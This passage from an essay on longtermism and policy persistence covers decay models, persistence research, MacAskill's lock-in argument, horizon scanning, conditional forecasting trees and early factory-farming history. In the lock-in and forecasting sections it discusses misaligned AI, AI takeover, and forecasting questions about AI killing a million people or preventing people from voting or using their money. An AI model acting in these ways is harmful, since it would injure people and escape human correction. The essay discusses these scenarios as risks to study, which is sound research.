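The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses the same idea over much longer periods. In his model, an action puts the world into a better state than it would otherwise have been in, and there is a constant chance of an event that nullifies the difference. Such an event may destroy the better state, or bring it about in the world where nobody acted. The probability that the action still matters after *t* years is about *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* now covers both kinds of event. To find the action's expected value, you multiply the value at stake in each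 year by this probability and add up the results.

The total is very sensitive to *r* if the value at stake grows. If the yearly value is constant, halving *r* doubles the total. If it grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, halving *r* multiplies the total by 16.

#### Why the rate falls

Freitas-Groff finds that the effect of a narrow win fades more slowly as time passes. He puts the effect's half-life at about 50 years, by which time the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers has shrunk from 100 points to about 50. At a constant rate, the gap would halve again to 25 points by year 100, but he finds about 40.

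The average chance that a surviving policy ends each year can fall over time even if no single policy becomes less likely to end. Suppose half of all policies have a 5 percent chance of ending each year and the other half have a 0.5 percent chance. After 50 years, about 8 percent of the first group and 78 percent of the second are still in force. Nine in ten surviving policies are then from the second group, so the average yearly chance of ending has fallen from 2.75 percent to about 0.9 percent.

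The mixture also changes the expected duration. The fragile policies last 20 years on average and the durable ones 200, for an overall average of 110. Averaging the two rates first and then taking 1/*r* would give only 36 years. It therefore helps to find out which group a new policy probably belongs to, for example by looking at similar policies in other states.

We can use the same figures to check where the estimate of 150 years comes from. If the gap falls from 100 points to 50 in the first half-century and to 40 in the second, passage adds between 45 and 60 years during the first hundred. If the gap then keeps shrinking at the average rate of the second half-century, about 0.45 percent a year, passage adds another 90 years. The total is 135 to 150 years, but most of it falls in a period nobody has observed yet. A searcher can be fairly confident that passing a policy in a close vote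 adds about 50 years to its life, but the other hundred are a forecast.

### Leaders and luck

A leader's death, like a close vote, is an accident that can change what a country does. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether economic growth changes when a national leader dies in office. They looked at deaths from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes, because the timing of these deaths has nothing to do with the economy. Simply comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, since voters tend to remove leaders during recessions and coups are less common when growth is high.

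Jones and Olken's data cover 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, 65 died of natural causes, 12 died in accidents and 28 were assassinated. Jones and Olken left out the assassinations, because the unrest that leads to a killing might also affect growth. Of the remaining 77 deaths, 57 had enough data on growth.

For each death, they compared average growth in the years just before and just after. Growth varies from year to year, so they calculated how large these changes should be if leaders made no difference, and found that the actual changes were larger. They also ranked each change against changes in the same country at other times. If leaders mattered, more of these ranks would fall near the top or bottom, instead of being evenly spread.

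Jones and Olken estimate that a difference of one standard deviation in the quality of a leader changes growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make an economy about 16 percent larger after ten years. A leader's death affected growth in autocracies, especially where the ruler faced no parties or legislature, but made no detectable difference in democracies. They also found substantial changes in monetary policy, but the evidence for fiscal and trade policy was ambiguous at best.

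They later studied assassination attempts, where luck often determines whether the leader survives. A country where a bullet narrowly misses the leader is otherwise much like one where it hits. On average, countries where an assassin killed an autocrat moved toward democracy compared with countries where the attempt failed, and the change lasted. The earlier study measured growth and policy, so this one is better evidence that chance can alter institutions. Some of the difference may come from the failed attempts, though, because an autocrat who survives may tighten his control.

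Individual politicians matter in democracies too, although their effects are narrower than a change in national growth. *Long-term Consequences of Election Results* studies close elections to American legislatures. The winner's party affected the voting record of the seat's representative for more than a decade in the House and state upper chambers, and for more than two decades in the Senate and state lower chambers. Incumbents did not seem to adapt their votes over time, and voters did not seem to punish them for this.

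None of these findings shows an advocate how to get the outcome she wants. Jones and Olken's tests detect unusually large changes in growth in either direction, so a rise after one leader's death and a fall after another's both count as evidence that leaders matter. An advocate could know that an autocracy's next leader will make a large difference to growth without knowing whether growth will rise or fall.

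### Traces of old institutions

The close-vote evidence covers effects lasting up to about a century. Economists have looked for longer-lasting effects by comparing places today with the same places in the distant past. Melissa Dell (2010), for example, studied the *mita*, under which Spain forced men from certain districts of Peru and Bolivia to work in silver and mercury mines until 1812. She compared places on either side of the *mita*'s old boundary in Peru and found that those inside were still poorer about two centuries later. Other studies link the slave trade to low incomes in modern Africa, and medieval massacres of Jews to support for the Nazis in the same German towns.

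If these results are right, some institutions have effects that last for centuries after the institutions end. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argued that many of these results might be statistical accidents. Nearby places tend to be alike, so a hundred neighbouring towns may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones. A researcher who treats the hundred towns as independent will be far too confident in the result.

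Maps also have broad trends. In Italy, for instance, many things vary from north to south, including things that have no effect on each other. An old map and a modern one that share such a trend will usually be strongly correlated.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, show how serious this can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome", generated independently of each other. Nearby towns had similar values, as in real data. They tested for a relationship using a common method that ignores geography. When no relationship exists, the *t*-statistic, the usual measure of statistical strength, should be above 2 or below −2 only about 5 percent of the time. In their simulations this happened 38 percent of the time, and 8 percent of the results exceeded 4. Noise alone can therefore quite often produce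 values of 4 or 5, which defenders of persistence research had been able to cite as too large to come from selective reporting.

Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 studies in major journals. Accounting for broad geographic trends alone made 11 of the results statistically insignificant. They also used a fuller method, which removes trends more flexibly and groups places into a few large regions to allow for similarity between neighbours. With this method, only two results remained significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at the 10 percent level. In two-thirds of the studies, at least one region showed the opposite relationship to the study as a whole.

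The original studies have good defenses, several of which Conley and Kelly concede. An insignificant result does not show there was no effect, because the data may be too weak to detect one. Conley and Kelly tested a single regression from each paper, and others may hold up better. Different control variables or a better measure of the historical institution might also separate a real effect from the noise. Some of the regional studies also rest on excellent historical research, which the statistical tests do not take into account.

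Their criticism therefore lowers confidence in very long effects but does not show that such effects are rare. The *mita* is not proof that a modern labour law could matter in 2300. The close-vote study has much less of this problem, because whether a measure gets 49.6 or 50.4 percent should not follow a smooth geographic pattern, and the comparison does not depend on differences between rich and poor regions.

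The choice of which institutions to study is also biased. Economists look for the modern effects of the *mita* or the slave trade because these were enormous and lasted for centuries. Even if every such study were correct, the average colonial regulation might have had no lasting effect.

### Washing out

Longtermists care about periods much longer than a century, and under the decay model effects are unlikely to last that long. If an effect has a 1 percent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. According to the washing-out objection, later events override almost everything people do now, so nobody can expect to improve the distant future by changing a policy.

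Some longtermists accept the objection but make an exception for human extinction, because it is permanent. On this view, anyone who cares about the distant future should try to keep humanity alive and leave the quality of its future to later generations. MacAskill disagrees in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that an action can matter in the very long run if its effect could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably raises or lowers the expected value of the future.

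He also thinks extinction is a less special case than it seems, because others might take humanity's place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at over 50 percent. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75 percent less than it would be if nobody replaced us.

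#### How the rate could fall close to zero

MacAskill accepts that past societies have changed constantly, but he doubts that this must continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He argues that *r* in the decay model could fall close to zero this century. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, their successors had other values, new inventions upset their plans, or rivals defeated them. Advanced technology could remove each of these causes.

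MacAskill's main example is an institution that AI enforces. A government with no serious rival could train an AI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The government could then make every military and police AI loyal to that constitution, keep copies of the original system in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from it. MacAskill takes this argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify the other's systems.

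People might also design the beings that come after them. Parents have never been able to fix their children's values, but the makers of an AI might choose its preferences precisely, and the same could later become possible for biological children. A dictator who designed his subjects this way would have little need for surveillance, because they would sincerely approve of him. Even without a dictator, each generation might give the next its own moral views, which would remove one of the main ways those views have improved.

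Any of this would be easier to maintain under a world government or a single dominant country, which would face no outside pressure. Space settlement could have a similar effect without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that first receive them could hold them indefinitely. The rule for dividing them up, whether by auction or by first arrival, would then affect the distribution of power for as long as people live there.

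A group does not need all of this technology at the start. It might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, if the group has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, 5 percent in the second, 2.5 percent in the third and so on, its chance of never losing power is about 81 percent, compared with zero in the model with a constant rate.

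MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that assumes advanced AI will arrive within our lifetimes and enormously speed up other technology. He has a stronger case that the mechanisms behind this fall are possible than that they will occur.

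MacAskill suggests that the American founders might turn out to have shaped the very long-run future, if the United States leads in advanced AI and builds their liberal values into institutions that AI enforces. On this view, a policy with ordinary persistence could have very long-run effects, because it has to last only until such institutions form. If that took 30 years, a policy with the 50-year half-life from the close-vote study would keep about two-thirds of its effect until then. But the policy would also have to influence the new institutions, and most state referendums probably wouldn't.

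Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a reason to doubt that events would proceed so smoothly. He criticises different forecasts, in which people gradually lose control to AI, for leaving out organised resistance and social conflict. He argues that people would react to the expectation of advanced AI before it arrived, and that their reactions could stop or reverse the trend. Similar reactions could stop a group that was visibly trying to secure permanent power. But Jedlička also expects path dependence and lock-in, so conflict would not necessarily prevent lock-in.

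#### Lasting influence need not be good

A more basic criticism is that MacAskill's mechanisms support the claim that some effects could be permanent, but do much less to show that someone today could predict which effects will be beneficial in a million years. His third condition requires that kind of prediction.

Part of MacAskill's answer is that his opponents make such predictions too. Most people who worry about AI taking over think that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans, although both might last equally long. If they can judge that, he sees no strong reason why they could not also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. A critic could reply that human societies have much more in common with each other than with an AI civilisation, but MacAskill thinks that different human futures would still vary greatly in value.

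His argument is most convincing for outcomes that are bad on almost any view. People who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be cruel, and a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him. So preventing a permanent dictatorship would probably be good. It is much harder to say which constitution an AI should enforce, or who should own the stars.

The US Constitution of 1787 protected liberties that many people still value, but it also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and slavery remained legal in much of the country until a civil war and an amendment ended it. If the founders had been able to make their text permanent, slavery might have lasted as long as the liberties did. This gives anyone who is unsure of their own values a reason to prefer lasting arrangements that later generations can correct, even though those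 generations could also undo them.

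## How candidate decisions are found

An advocate in 1995 could have scored Section 230 only if she had heard of it, and most people who cared about the internet were watching the indecency ban. A searcher therefore needs a way to list decisions that are not yet in the news. This section compares five methods that can produce such a list, using the example of fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where melting ice is opening a stretch of the high seas to boats.

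### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for weak early signs of threats, opportunities and other developments. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of research on invasive species, argues that many studies misapply the term to things such as lists of species likely to arrive soon or surveys of topics people already find pressing.

The conservation scientist William Sutherland has run a scan every year since 2009. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe how the 17th one worked:

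1. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues, after consulting about 700 people between them. This produced 96 issues, which fell to 88 after the organisers merged duplicates and removed some that were out of scope.
2. Each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and its possible effect on biodiversity over the next five to ten years. The organisers sent out the list in three different orders, so that the same issues did not always come last, when people were tired.
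3. The organisers took 35 issues to a workshop. Before it, each participant looked into four or five issues that somebody else had submitted.
4. The group discussed each issue and scored it again. The 15 with the highest median ranks made the final list.

This is a version of the Delphi technique. As *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* explains, the technique lets people record a private judgement and then revise it after hearing what others know. It is also cheap, with The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) putting the conservation scan's annual budget at £9,000.

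*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced the 15 topics from the first scan through the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

Eleven of the 15 topics mattered at least moderately within a decade, but this count covers only the topics that the panel chose. If the panel had rejected 60 others and 44 of those had mattered just as much, choosing 15 topics at random would have worked equally well. The count also leaves out important developments that nobody submitted. In addition, Sutherland led both the scans and the review.

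The three topics that never emerged are a smaller problem. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) compares the scan to a risk register and argues that it is meant to prepare people rather than to predict accurately. Someone looking for pivotal decisions can take the same attitude, because a false alarm at this stage wastes only the time spent scoring it.

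In the Arctic case, the scan listed an issue five years before rules on it took effect. In 2016 the panel warned that boats might follow the retreating ice and fish the central Arctic without any rules. In 2021 an agreement between nine countries and the European Union took effect, barring unregulated fishing there for at least 16 years. The scan may not have contributed to the agreement, since Sutherland and colleagues say it is impossible to determine whether listing an issue affects what happens to it.

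#### Turning issues into decisions

A scan normally produces issues, and somebody still has to identify the decisions they involve. For example, the 2026 list includes the Tropical Forests Forever Facility, a $125 billion fund that Brazil has proposed. Its returns would pay tropical countries about $4 a year for each hectare of forest they keep. Sutherland and colleagues note that some definitions of "forest" include plantations, and under those definitions the money might not protect natural forest. The choice of definition is a candidate decision, and the sort of detail that a newspaper report on the fund would leave out.

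Some scans get closer to policy without this extra step. *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation* reports a scan in which 18 experts identified legislation as a key opportunity.

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* reports that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" tends to score higher than narrower issues because it includes many of them. But The Applied Ecologist reports that the most successful issues have often been specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, because vague issues are hard to respond to. Organisers can reduce this bias by asking for issues of similar breadth.

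The emphasis on novelty is a more serious defect for this purpose. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* describes a process in which participants gave any well-known issue a score near 1, however important it was. The 2026 panel left out recent cuts in conservation funding for a similar reason. This suits a scan meant to tell conservationists something new, but a well-known decision can still be pivotal, so a searcher who copies the method should score novelty separately or drop it.

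Software can read far more than 26 people can, but someone has to choose the search terms. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* points out that experts can notice things that are not yet online or have no established keywords. Generative AI produced two of the issues submitted to Sutherland's 2026 scan, and neither reached the final 15.

### Working backwards

A searcher can also work backward from the distant future, which planners call backcasting. She describes an outcome, asks what would have to happen shortly before it, then before that, and continues until she reaches a decision that a person or institution could make in the next few years.

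Suppose fishing fleets have emptied the central Arctic of fish by 2060. Then either the agreement that bans commercial fishing there has ended, its members are ignoring it, or boats from other countries have moved in. These possibilities depend on three earlier decisions: whether the members renew the agreement, whether they pay for satellite tracking of ships, and whether they persuade other fishing nations to join.

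Starting from a bad outcome often yields better candidates than starting from a good one. If a disaster requires five things to go wrong, preventing any one of them is enough, whereas a good outcome that requires five things to go right needs all five. But this works only when every step is necessary. The three routes to an empty Arctic are alternatives, so blocking one doesn't prevent that outcome.

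People can easily mistake an unnecessary step for a necessary one, because a chain of events seems convincing once it is written down. If each link in a chain of five has an 80 percent chance of being necessary, given that the others are, the chance that all five are necessary is only about a third. It helps to look, at each link, for another way the same outcome could come about.

Many attempts also stop before they reach a specific decision. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists* breaks large questions about the future into smaller ones. Its questions on totalitarianism include which political changes would make a lasting totalitarian regime more likely, whether moves toward world government would do so, and whether those moves would reduce other risks. This is useful, but "moves toward world government" is too broad for a parliament to vote on next year. Someone who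 knows the relevant treaties and legislatures has to narrow the question further, to a particular clause or vote.

The method also finds only decisions that lead to outcomes the searcher has thought of. Convergence Analysis asks how likely it is that important risks remain unnoticed and how often people have discovered new ones in the past. Horizon scanning can partly make up for this limitation, since it doesn't require anyone to know where a development will lead.

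### Scenario branch points

Scenario writers start from the present and write several possible histories of the same future period. The searcher then looks for where they diverge. Suppose two histories of the Arctic are identical until 2037, when the members of a fishing agreement renew it in one and let it lapse in the other. If one history then ends with plenty of fish and the other with none, the decision whether to renew is a candidate.

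The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran a workshop that combined scenarios with forecasts. The organisers started with four possible states of the world in 2030 and used judgements from subject experts and professional forecasters to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend). Adding probabilities to scenarios is useful because a vivid scenario can be very unlikely.

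Some branch points aren't decisions. The two Arctic histories might diverge because a survey finds large stocks of cod in one and hardly any fish in the other. No minister can choose the survey's result, but it is still worth recording, because a discovery of cod might start a rush to fish and create a policy window.

Writers may also exaggerate the importance of a choice because a story needs a turning point. One test is to reverse the choice and work out what would plausibly follow. If the agreement lapses but there are too few fish to pay for the fuel, no fleet comes. The renewal then has little contingency, because the outcome is the same without it.

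Scenario writers can't cover every possible future, because even ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 combinations. They normally write three or four scenarios, so they may leave out a pivotal decision because it goes the same way in all of them. This is most likely when everyone assumes there is only one way to do something. Listing what all the scenarios have in common and asking who could change it helps to find these decisions.

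### Calendars of scheduled decisions

Some decisions have a date that anyone can look up years ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 and provided for a conference 25 years later to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

To make a calendar, the searcher goes through treaties, laws with expiry dates, elections and budgets. For each date, she records who will decide, what the options are, and what will happen if nobody acts. This default matters a great deal. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, so the ban's opponents only had to prevent a renewal, and the ban lapsed in 2004. If the ban had been permanent, they would have needed to pass a repeal.

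The Arctic agreement's 16-year period ends in 2037, so that year goes on the calendar. An advocate who wants to change the agreement's terms should also mark an earlier date, because governments will probably settle their positions well before 2037.

A change of government is another date to prepare for. *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the organisation's work with more than 100 people on proposals for the administration that took office in 2025. It recommends having the research and an implementation plan ready beforehand. It also calls a president's first 100 days crucial for major legislation, since political capital is typically highest then. This is practical advice from an organisation that runs such a programme, and it doesn't compare these proposals with ones that arrived later.

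If a proposal can't pass by itself, FAS suggests adding it to another bill or to a report that officials must produce every year. Section 230, for example, became law as part of a larger bill. So a calendar should include bills that are likely to pass, even if their main subject is irrelevant, and the amendments that could be added to them.

The first rules for a new industry rarely have a fixed date, so the searcher has to record the event that would trigger them instead. For example, at the time of the 2026 conservation scan, the International Seabed Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts for deep-sea mining, covering 1.5 million square kilometres, but commercial mining had not begun. Sutherland and colleagues add that no mechanism existed for monitoring how far mining affects biodiversity worldwide. The first monitoring rules are therefore a candidate decision, and an application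 to mine commercially could be the trigger.

Most entries on a calendar will be routine. A date shows that somebody has to decide, but it is no evidence that the result is open or will matter for long. A well-known date may also attract so much lobbying from both sides that a newcomer has little leverage. Calendars also miss ideas that come from individuals. In the 1950s, a calendar could have included the negotiations for the Treaty of Rome, but not the customs official's suggestion that became Article 177.

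### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute starts with a long-term forecast and looks for nearer events that would change it. *Conditional Trees*, by the institute's researchers (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), describes a tree in which each node is an event that may or may not happen, and the branches show how likely the final outcome would be in each case. The method draws on people who know the subject to turn a distant yes-or-no question into a list of nearer questions, ranked by how informative they are.

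#### How to compute a question's informativeness

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that boats will be fishing the central Arctic commercially in 2060. She considers three nearer questions:

| Question | Chance of yes | 2060 forecast if yes | 2060 forecast if no | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will any member leave the agreement by 2037? | 20% | 60% | 10% | 21% |
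| Will all ten members abandon it by 2030? | 1% | 95% | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| Will summer sea ice reach a record low by 2030? | 50% | 22% | 18% | 0.25% |

The average of the forecasts in each row, weighted by the chance of each answer, has to equal her current forecast of 20 percent. In the first row, 0.2 × 60 plus 0.8 × 10 is 20.

McCaslin and colleagues measure how far an answer would move a forecast with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the forecast moves from *p* to *q*, it is:

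*D* = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For the first question, a yes moves the forecast from 0.2 to 0.6, which gives a *D* of about 0.551. A no moves it from 0.2 to 0.1, which gives about 0.053. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

0.2 × 0.551 + 0.8 × 0.053 = 0.153

She would learn the most from the outcome itself, which would move her forecast to 1 or 0 and be worth 0.722 by the same calculation. The first question is worth 0.153, or about 21 percent of that maximum. Dividing by the maximum allows comparisons between people who start with very different forecasts, since someone who is already almost certain has little left to learn.

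A yes to the second question would move her forecast furthest, but the answer is almost sure to be no, and she would learn very little from that. The third could easily go either way, but neither answer would change her forecast much. A good question has a real chance of a surprising answer that would change the forecast a lot.

#### The study of AI risk

McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, for about an hour each. The interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events that would greatly raise it and were at least 10 percent likely to happen by a date before 2100, usually 2030 at first. They then repeated the exercise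 for later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

Interviewees rarely named events precisely enough for a forecaster to judge whether they had happened, so a team of writers turned their answers into 75 exact questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick estimates, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a short list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. In the end, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

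Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular questions from the websites. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but this could have been chance. The top question was whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 without anybody intending it, and experts would judge the response ineffective. It scored 6.3 percent of the maximum, while the best website question scored 0.28 percent.

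The comparison somewhat favours the interviews. Most of the 13 questions had already been selected for informativeness, while the researchers chose the website questions from a set of 265 for their popularity. People on those websites pick questions for many reasons, such as wanting to know who will win an election. A fairer test would filter both sets in the same way. Still, most readers find forecasting questions by popularity, and the study suggests that popularity is a poor guide to what would change a long-term forecast.

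The filter was also sometimes wrong. It screened out the question about a million deaths, and the researchers later restored it. A low-scoring question they had picked at random came second when experts rated the 2030 questions. McCaslin et al. found that their colleagues' rankings only weakly predicted what the experts would say.

The ranking of individual questions is even less reliable. Among the questions about 2030, both groups gave the highest score to one about AI systems preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. But most of the superforecasters' score came from one person, who thought such an event had a 0.5 percent chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. No difference between two questions' scores was statistically significant in either group.

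The experts' average estimate of the risk was about 17 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.25 percent. The two groups also disagreed about which questions would be informative. The most informative question for the experts was whether, by 2070, anyone would have built a highly capable AI that also passed tests of being aligned with human intentions. It scored 14.7 percent of the maximum for them and 0.37 percent for the superforecasters. The list of informative questions therefore depends on whom the researchers ask, so it is better to keep separate lists for people who disagree.

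The scores come from forecasts of how people would change their minds, and people may not change them as predicted. Forecasters often began with impossible probabilities, rating extinction together with a nearer event as more likely than extinction alone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again once the 2030 questions have answers. They also report that interviewees tended to name dramatic, unlikely events, and that the work was expensive. In future they would write only one or two questions per interview. They also suggest working backwards in the interview, from the latest date toward the present. They expect this would produce different questions but do not know whether the questions would be better.

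#### Informative questions and decisions that someone can influence

An event can be very informative about an outcome even if changing the event would not affect that outcome. McCaslin and colleagues let interviewees name any event that would change their forecasts, whether or not the event would help cause the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that a big fishing company will order 20 trawlers built for ice, and puts the chance of Arctic fishing at 60 percent if it does and 10 percent if it doesn't. These are the same numbers as for a member leaving the agreement, so the two questions are equally informative. But the company would order the trawlers because it expected the Arctic to open. If an advocate persuaded it to cancel, another company would probably go instead, and the chance of Arctic fishing would hardly change.

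To value an attempt to influence an event, we need to know what would happen if someone brought it about or prevented it:

change in the outcome's probability = Δ*p* × (*P*ₘ − *P*ₙ)

Δ*p* is how much the attempt changes the event's chance, *P*ₘ is the outcome's probability if someone makes the event happen, and *P*ₙ is its probability if someone prevents it. If diplomats can reduce the chance of a member leaving from 20 to 15 percent, and the departure would cause the whole difference between 60 and 10 percent, they reduce the chance of Arctic fishing by 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 percentage points. For the trawlers, the difference in brackets is close to zero, so even a successful campaign barely changes the outcome's probability.

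A decision can be worth working on even if it makes a poor forecasting question. If nobody expects a treaty to pass, forecasting it teaches us little, because its failure would surprise no one. But if a campaign could raise its chance of passing from 1 to 10 percent, and the treaty would do a great deal of good, it may still be an excellent thing to work on. Keeping only the most informative questions would exclude such decisions.

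After collecting forecasts of a risk, the Forecasting Research Institute separately asks experts and skilled forecasters which policies would reduce it most and what they would cost. *About FRI* lists these conditional policy forecasts as a separate line of work. A searcher can do something similar by asking, for each informative question, who could change the answer. If nobody could, the event may still be useful to put on the calendar as a trigger for action.

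### A checklist of signs

Together, the five methods can produce more candidates than anyone has time to score. The following signs help to decide which to score first. They are rules of thumb and don't account for significance, so even the Paris traffic rule of 1794 would do well on most of them.

- The decision sets the first rules for an activity. Scenarios and calendars are good at finding these. Early choices can count for more, like the first balls in Pierson's urn, and companies that don't yet exist can't lobby. But if every likely drafter would write the same rule, it has little contingency.
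- Few people decide, as in Germany in January 1933. A small group is easier to persuade for someone who can reach it, but for everybody else it may offer less leverage than a referendum.
- Reversal would be costly. Working backwards tends to expose this sign, because the searcher has to ask at each step whether people could still change course. Some of the mineral crusts that interest deep-sea miners took millions of years to form, so a later ban could not restore them. A permissive first rule on mining is therefore harder to undo than a strict one, which a later government could relax.
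- Later cases will follow it, as happened with Article 177. Sutherland and colleagues think the success or failure of the Brazilian forest fund could strongly influence tropical conservation, and if other funds copy its definition of a forest, the first choice will count many times over. The searcher should look for evidence that somebody intends to copy the decision, since people call almost everything a precedent.
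- Nobody has organised against it yet. Horizon scanning is the best source of these decisions, because it looks for issues that few people know about. An advocate who arrives before the opposing lobbies may have unusual leverage, and the close-vote findings on news coverage also give some support to quiet decisions. However, a lack of opponents may only mean that little is at stake. It helps to ask who would lose money or power if the decision went the other way, and whether they would fight once they noticed.

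## Whether animal advocates missed a chance before factory farming spread

Some animal advocates believe their predecessors missed a chance to regulate factory farming, which means keeping large numbers of animals indoors in close confinement, before an opposing lobby had organised. If advocates had asked for rules while the industry was small, few farmers would have lost money, and the rules might have been easy to win. By the time most advocates took an interest, factory farms supplied much of the country's meat and eggs and had lobbyists to defend them. Other industries that are small today may grow in the same way, so advocates should look for them now. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Case Against Octopus Farming* makes this argument about octopuses, and Faunalytics' *Out Of The Wild* makes it about insects.

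The argument assumes that animal advocates had a chance to act before factory farming spread. Checking this means finding out what they were doing while the farms grew and what they could have done instead.

### What the early societies worked on

Organised animal protection began in Britain. Richard Martin helped pass a law against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822, and two years later he helped found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA). Henry Bergh founded an American counterpart in New York in 1866. Both societies worked mainly to protect horses and other working animals.

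Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Lewis Bollard, February 23, 2017* records an interview with the officer who ran the grant-maker's farm animal work. Bollard says that from the 1870s to the 1950s, groups in both countries concentrated on animal experiments and pets, and built networks of shelters. He thinks they paid little attention to farms partly because farms gave less cause for concern at the time.

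Animal advocates paid some attention to farm animals before factory farming spread. An American law of 1873 required anyone moving farm animals across state lines to give them five hours' rest after 28 hours of travel. The American Humane Association, founded in 1877, made enforcing this law one of its first tasks.

### How the farms grew

Farmers began keeping hens in cages in the 1920s, and the practice spread after the Second World War. Pigs came later, with Bollard dating their continuous close confinement to the 1970s and 1980s. The United States Department of Agriculture's counts of broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, show how quickly that part of the industry grew:

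| Year | Broilers raised in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1934 | 34 million |
| 1940 | 143 million |
| 1950 | 631 million |
| 1960 | 1.8 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion |
| 2000 | 8.3 billion |

Between 1934 and 1960, the number of broilers produced in the United States doubled about every four and a half years. Britain started later, going from a few million broilers a year in the early 1950s to well over a hundred million by the mid-1960s. In The New York Review of Books in 2016, the philosopher Peter Singer put American production of all farm animals at 1.5 billion in 1960 and 9 billion at the time he wrote. His 1960 figure looks too low, since the US Department of Agriculture counted more broilers alone that year, but on either figure most of the increase came after 1960.

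Private inventions drove much of this growth. Vox's *How factory farming took over America* lists faster-growing breeds, antibiotics that kept crowded animals alive, and fertilisers and tractors that made feed cheap. Governments helped too. The US government gave farmers subsidies and loans, and from 1951 the Food and Drug Administration let them put antibiotics in feed without a vet's prescription. Britain guaranteed farmers' prices from 1947, and in 1953 Parliament let farmers feed penicillin to pigs and poultry.

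American lawmakers also left farm animals out of laws that protected other animals. *A Brave New Jungle* (Pearce 2011) explains that the Animal Welfare Act of 1966 does not cover livestock and that the federal slaughter law does not cover poultry. Most states' cruelty laws exempt either farm animals or any farming practice that is "customary". The second kind of exemption lets farmers set their own legal standard, because a practice becomes lawful once enough of them adopt it.

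### When criticism arrived

*Bearing Witness* (Kirchhelle 2021) traces British criticism of factory farming to about 1960, when a small group called the Crusade Against All Cruelty to Animals pushed a leaflet through Ruth Harrison's door. That same year John Dugdale, a member of Parliament, introduced a bill to control intensive methods of food production, but it failed. Harrison began writing *Animal Machines*, her book on the subject, in 1961, and it was published in March 1964. *The Observer* printed articles from it that month, and by the end of the month the agriculture ministry had decided to set up a committee.

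In December 1965, a British committee chaired by the zoologist Roger Brambell recommended that every farm animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs, according to *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals*. Parliament passed a law on farm animal welfare in 1968, but the detailed codes that followed in 1971 were voluntary. Britain banned veal crates from 1990 and stalls for pregnant sows from 1999. The standard battery cage, in which a hen could do few of the things on Brambell's list, remained legal until 2012.

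### Could advocates have known?

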